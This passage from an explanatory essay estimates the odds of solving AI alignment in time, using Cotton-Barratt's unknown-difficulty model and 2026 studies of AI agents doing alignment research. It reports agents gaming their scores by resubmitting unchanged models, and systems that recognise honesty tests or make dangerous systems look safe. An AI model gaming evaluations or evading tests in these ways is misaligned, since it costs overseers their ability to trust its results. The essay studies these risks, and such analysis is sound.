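| Superforecasters on the panel | AI beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047, if before 2100 |
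| Experts on the panel | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |

All of these except Irving's are median forecasts, meaning the forecaster or group thinks the milestone is about as likely to come before the date as after it. The panel gave an 80 percent chance that the milestone comes before 2100, so its overall chance of the milestone by 2050 is only about 40 percent. In August the AI Futures Project reported that its timelines had shortened slightly.

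Much of the gap comes from definitions, since Kokotajlo's milestone covers only programming and the panel's covers almost every desk job. The panel's forecast may also be too slow. In another 2026 report, the Forecasting Research Institute notes that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Alignment could also become urgent before AI is fully general, because a system only has to outperform its checkers at the task it is doing. For example, AI has already produced a mathematical proof that nobody can follow.

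The time available could therefore be anything from about two years to several decades.

### How long does a problem of unknown difficulty take?

In *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014), Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician then at Oxford, proposed a way to estimate how long a solution will take. His method is for problems that people have to solve only once, such as building an economical fusion reactor or writing down a concrete description of human values. Nobody knows how much work these will take, even to within a factor of ten.

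He assumes that people solve a problem completely once their total work on it reaches a threshold, and not at all before then. Since we don't know the scale of the threshold, he suggests treating ranges with the same ratio of top to bottom as equally likely to contain it. For example, it is as likely to lie between 10,000 and 20,000 researcher-years as between one million and two million. Each doubling of the total work therefore adds the same chance of success.

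Suppose researchers have put in E researcher-years without success, and D is the most the problem could plausibly need. We can rule out every threshold below E. If the total work grows to k times E, the chance that researchers solve the problem along the way is

ln k / ln(D/E).

The fraction is the share of the remaining range that the new work covers, measured on a logarithmic scale.

We can apply this to alignment using invented numbers. Suppose people have already spent 5,000 researcher-years on alignment, and solving it could take up to 10 million. D/E is then 2,000, and its natural logarithm is about 7.6. If 1,500 people work for three years, the total rises from 5,000 to 9,500, a factor of 1.9. The logarithm of 1.9 is 0.64, and 0.64 / 7.6 is about 8 percent.

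| Time available | 1,500 researchers | 3,000 researchers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 years | 8% | 14% |
| 10 years | 18% | 26% |
| 24 years (to 2050) | 28% | 36% |

With 1,500 researchers, the chance of a solution reaches 50 percent after about 146 years. The inputs to this estimate are invented, so its closeness to the 117-year half-life of well-known mathematical conjectures is not evidence that it is right.

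The three-year figure isn't very sensitive to the upper limit. It rises to 12 percent if the limit is one million researcher-years and falls to 5 percent if it is a billion. It depends more on which part of the problem people work on. Suppose only a tenth of the research, past and future, addresses the hard part. The hard part has had 500 researcher-years and gets 150 more each year, which gives a chance of about 6 percent in three years. If all 1,500 people moved to the hard part, the chance would be 23 percent. This assumes they would all be equally good at it, which they wouldn't, but it shows why a dedicated effort could matter a great deal even without hiring anyone new.

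Extra work also helps more if the deadline is close. Another 100 researcher-years would add about 0.14 percentage points to the three-year figure and half as much to the ten-year figure, because people will do more work over ten years anyway.

### Where the estimate may be too high

The formula assumes that a solution exists. When a reader raised this, Cotton-Barratt answered that you multiply the result by the probability that one does. If that probability is 70 percent, the 8 percent becomes 6 and the 26 percent becomes 18. Failure should also make us less confident that a solution exists, though only slowly. After ten unsuccessful years with 1,500 researchers, the 70 percent would fall to about 66.

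The formula also treats people and years as interchangeable, so 3,000 people working for five years achieve as much as 1,500 working for ten. In practice, large groups duplicate work. If doubling the number of researchers raises useful output by only about 40 percent, 3,000 researchers have an 11 percent chance of success in three years rather than 14 percent.

Work that has to happen in order is a worse difficulty. A researcher can't build on a result before someone finds it, and some experiments take a long time. If there is an even chance that the solution needs at least five years of sequential work, that halves all the three-year figures, however many people join, but doesn't change the ten-year ones.

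Cotton-Barratt points out that a problem may combine a part of unknown difficulty with a predictable, repetitive part. If a new alignment method needed 20,000 researcher-years of routine engineering and testing after its discovery, 1,500 people would need about 13 years for that work alone. He also warns that a single sub-question may contain nearly all the difficulty, in which case solving the others would help little.

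When he rules out the thresholds that researchers have already passed, he assumes that they would have recognised a solution. That assumption is doubtful for alignment, so the 8 percent is a better estimate of the chance that somebody finds a solution than of the chance that everyone knows it is right.

However, the formula assigns no value to partial success, and Cotton-Barratt accepts that all-or-nothing is not always a good model. If Carlsmith is right that people only need AI systems they can trust with the remaining research, the threshold for success could be much lower.

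### What AI researchers can already do

AI systems could change these figures more than any hiring programme. If they did as much useful alignment research each year as 100,000 people, the chance of a solution within three years in the example would rise from 8 to 54 percent. Two studies from the summer of 2026 tested what AI systems can do as researchers, and they give very different impressions.

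The more encouraging one comes from Anthropic and its collaborators. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, chose ten faults that researchers can already measure with public tests, including flattery, deception and reward hacking. For each fault they set five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to work on a small open model. The agents worked in a loop for up to 48 hours:

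1. An agent reads a survey of earlier research and the results that the other agents have posted.
2. It proposes a training method and describes it in a short paper before seeing any results.
3. Another AI system checks the code for shortcuts, such as training on the test questions or copying a stronger model's answers.
4. The method trains the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
5. A separate program scores the model and posts the result.

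The score is the share of the gap to perfection that the method closes. If a model was honest in 60 percent of cases before training and 80 percent after, the method has closed half the gap. The program combines the scores from three to five tests so that the total is zero if any one of them shows no improvement.

The agents reduced all ten faults, and their best methods also worked on a held-out test and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But the agents did not remove the faults. In two of the comparisons on flattery, the full system closed only 23 and 29 percent of the gap.

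Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety for ideas. These people proposed 30 methods for seven of the ten faults, with up to eight hours for each, and the agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven. The agents took about six hours on average to get ahead. The comparison favours the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The people couldn't see their results and try again, whereas the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts. Surprisingly, agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own.

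In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 produced training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65 percent on an alignment audit, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. If each generation of AI is to align the next, less capable models would need to help train more capable ones in this way. But Sonnet had been trying to improve the score on that same audit, and the early version had already received some training relevant to alignment.

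About 2.4 percent of the agents' attempts involved cheating, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged model to get a luckier score. A more serious limit is that every fault in the study already had a test. Chen and colleagues point out that agents have nothing to improve against if a fault is new or rare. They also worry that the most important faults will appear only when a model works for days at a time, which would make each experiment take far longer than 30 minutes. Alignment might then improve more slowly than capability.

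### When there is no score to improve

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on research without a score. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers, so that the answers couldn't be looked up, and gave each to an agent running on Opus 4.8. One question was how far people can control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when data in tables no longer resembles what a model learned from. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for using the model, and a further budget for experiments. Researchers behind the original papers then graded the results, because Kirgis and colleagues consider ordinary conference review too overloaded and erratic to rely on.

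They rejected both papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments and a lot of debugging. The graders also liked the literature reviews and thought the agents' first hypotheses were much like their own. The agents then made poor decisions about what to do with them:

- One planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on an approach after five.
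- Both dropped their most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests, and presented the failures as findings. One grader called this "proof by example".
- Both finished with more than half of their credit unspent.
- AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human graders later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

The last of these is oddly hopeful, because if AI systems can criticise bad research before they can do good research, developers might use that criticism to train better AI researchers. But both papers were bad, so the study doesn't show whether the reviewer could tell good papers from bad ones or would reject everything.

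Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them and had already answered the same questions in their own way. Kapoor and his co-author Arvind Narayanan are also known for expecting AI to change the world slowly. Kirgis and colleagues published the reviews and most of the records, and got similar results when they repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software. But the experiment tested models that companies have since improved on. Most of the colleagues the team surveyed beforehand were too pessimistic, expecting the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix.

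Both studies used Opus 4.8, so the different results probably have more to do with the tasks than the models. An agent that is given a score can try 150 methods and keep the best. Without a score, it has to judge which experiment is worth running and whether the result means anything. Much of what remains unsolved in alignment seems to require this kind of judgment.

### Who checks the AI researchers?

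Better models may soon write papers that experts would accept, but that isn't enough if the experts are wrong. Four researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, including Irving before he left for Resolution, take up this problem in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026). They assume that the AIs doing the research are not trying to sabotage anything, and argue that these AIs could still convince people that a dangerous system is safe.

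Some people imagine a chain in which each generation of AI helps show that the next is safe. At each step, somebody has to combine the evidence into an estimate of the risk. This involves judgements that can't be checked against known answers, such as how much a test for honesty reveals about a system much more capable than those the test was designed for.

Combining the evidence is hard because studies can share a weakness. Say ten studies all indicate that a system is safe, and each has a 10 percent chance of being misleading. If the studies are independent, the chance that all ten mislead is one in ten billion. But if all ten depend on the same honesty test, and there is a 5 percent chance that the system recognises it, the chance that all ten mislead is at least 5 percent. Using AIs as researchers makes such overlaps more likely, because thousands of copies of one model share the same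 training and blind spots. Chen and colleagues saw something like this in their own agents, which used variations on one approach in 98 percent of their methods against flattery.

Human researchers make mistakes too, and Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why an AI's mistakes would be harder to find. Developers train models to produce work that people approve of, which removes the errors people notice and leaves the others. Some mistakes would also be unlike human ones. For example, an agent might give a file a name that reveals to the model being tested that it is in a deception test, which few human researchers would do. Later, the AI's arguments may become too difficult for people to follow.

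As in Yudkowsky's first-try argument, people might not discover such an error until a company has released a misaligned system. The errors also accumulate along the chain. If each handover had a 95 percent chance of being sound, the chance that ten in a row were all sound would be only about 60 percent.

Bowkis and colleagues leave open the possibility that automated research could work. They want developers to find ways to train AI systems to make these judgements well. Developers could train the systems on easier tasks and predict what carries over, or split hard judgements into parts that people can check, but neither method is ready.

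### Would alignment research speed up as much as everything else?

Shah is more relaxed about this. He told Wiblin that the kind of alignment research he favours looks very similar to the research that makes AI more capable. An AI system that greatly speeds up one should therefore be able to speed up the other, provided companies are willing to devote computing power to it. He thinks the differences between the two are fairly large today but will be small by the time AI can do research by itself. He also expects the first AI systems that do research to be expensive and inefficient, so the full speed-up would take years rather than months.

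Even if Shah is right about this, speeding up alignment and capabilities research equally doesn't by itself mean the solution will come in time. Suppose that, without AI researchers, a solution would take 20 years and dangerous systems would take 10. If AI makes both kinds of research ten times faster, the solution takes two years and the dangerous systems take one, so the solution still comes second. Shah's argument is reassuring to somebody who already thinks alignment is keeping up, as he broadly does, but it gives no one else a reason to change their mind.

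AI may also speed up alignment research less than capability research. A commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research* points out that capability research eventually faces an objective test, such as whether the product earns money, while people have to judge alignment for themselves and may be wrong. Developers can also try again after failing to make a model more capable, but they may not be able to after failing to align one. Companies that assign most of their human researchers to capability may well do the same with AI researchers. A constant share for alignment could be enough if the whole workforce grows quickly, but only if alignment doesn't get harder even faster.

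In *Alignment bootstrapping is dangerous* (2025), Michael Dickens objects to the plan to have AI solve alignment. In his view, companies that intend to do this are admitting that they don't expect to solve it themselves. They are using an untried method on a problem of unknown difficulty, and failure could kill everyone. He compares them to a space agency that builds rockets out of wood because nobody has invented metalworking, and reports good progress because it has moved from maple to oak.

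Dickens goes too far when he writes that a problem of unknown difficulty is harder than you think. In Cotton-Barratt's model, not knowing the difficulty leaves some chance that the problem is easy. But Dickens doesn't need that claim, because a plan with a 54 percent chance of success has a 46 percent chance of failure, and nobody would accept those odds for a new aeroplane. He admits it is a respectable defence that a careful company with a bad plan may be better than a reckless one with a worse plan. But he says he has never heard anyone responsible for building or aligning superintelligence make it publicly in their official role. He wants companies to admit how risky their plans are and support a slowdown.

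Shah also thinks important work may fall behind, but he has governance in mind. Drafting rules and negotiating agreements take different skills from machine learning, and he suspects the people who do this work won't want to use AI for it. If he had to change careers, helping them move faster would be one of his top two choices.

### Why Resolution is betting on theory

Resolution accepts most of the case against automated research but is trying it anyway. Its founders think that superintelligence may come within a few years, and that AI companies' methods will not give good reason to be confident it will be safe before somebody builds it. With these methods, developers mostly find a fault and train it away without learning when the fix will stop working.

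Resolution is looking for principled reasons to expect that good behaviour in tests will continue elsewhere. For example, its researchers hope to prove that, under certain assumptions, a training procedure could make unsafe behaviour as rare as anyone likes, given enough training. They don't expect real neural networks to satisfy those assumptions exactly, so they would then have to test experimentally how closely a real system matches the theory.

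They also think that theory makes automation safer by giving people a second way to screen out bad ideas. Suppose AI researchers produce 1,000 ideas, of which ten are good, and an experiment passes 90 percent of the good ones and 10 percent of the bad. That leaves nine good ideas and 99 bad ones. If a theoretical check is equally accurate and makes different mistakes, about eight good ideas and ten bad ones survive both. People can examine 18 ideas much more carefully than 108. The advantage shrinks if an AI system makes the same mistake in both the theory and the experiment.

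Resolution's founders put several lines of research in one organisation partly to save time. If separate groups exchange ideas every six months and superintelligence is three years away, they get about six exchanges. The founders write that they don't know any approach that is highly likely to succeed, and that they are "not confident that automation will work in time". They chose to stay outside the AI companies so they can warn people loudly if they find only obstacles.

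### Buying time

Irving wants governments to slow the race towards superintelligence now, and thinks they should ideally have started already. He says this requires agreement among fairly few people, mainly the heads of AI companies, the leaders of a couple of countries and possibly some people in China. He complains that none of the company heads wants to slow down alone.

Some leaders of AI companies now say they want to slow down together. In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", which proposed placing outside evaluators in companies, coordinating within the industry and eventually cooperating between countries. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with him. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, according to ETV Bharat. The Associated Press reported that President Trump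 had vowed never to "stifle" AI.

In Cotton-Barratt's model, extra time helps at least as much as extra researchers. Doubling the time from three years to six raises the chance of a solution from 8 to 14 percent, and so does doubling the number of researchers. If there is also an even chance that the work requires five years of sequential steps, doubling the researchers gives only a 7 percent chance within three years, while doubling the time still gives 14 percent.

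A slowdown would be even more valuable if AI systems can do useful alignment research. Companies could then use the models they already have to speed up alignment while holding back work on stronger ones, which would break the symmetry Shah describes. With AI doing the work of 100,000 people, moving the deadline from three years to ten raises the chance from 54 to 70 percent.

These gains depend on what people do with the time. A company that stops training new models may cut its alignment staff too, and researchers can't study the faults of systems that nobody has built. A pause as short as OpenAI's two-week pause in the summer makes very little difference, since in the example with 1,500 researchers, even an extra month adds less than a fifth of a percentage point to the three-year figure.
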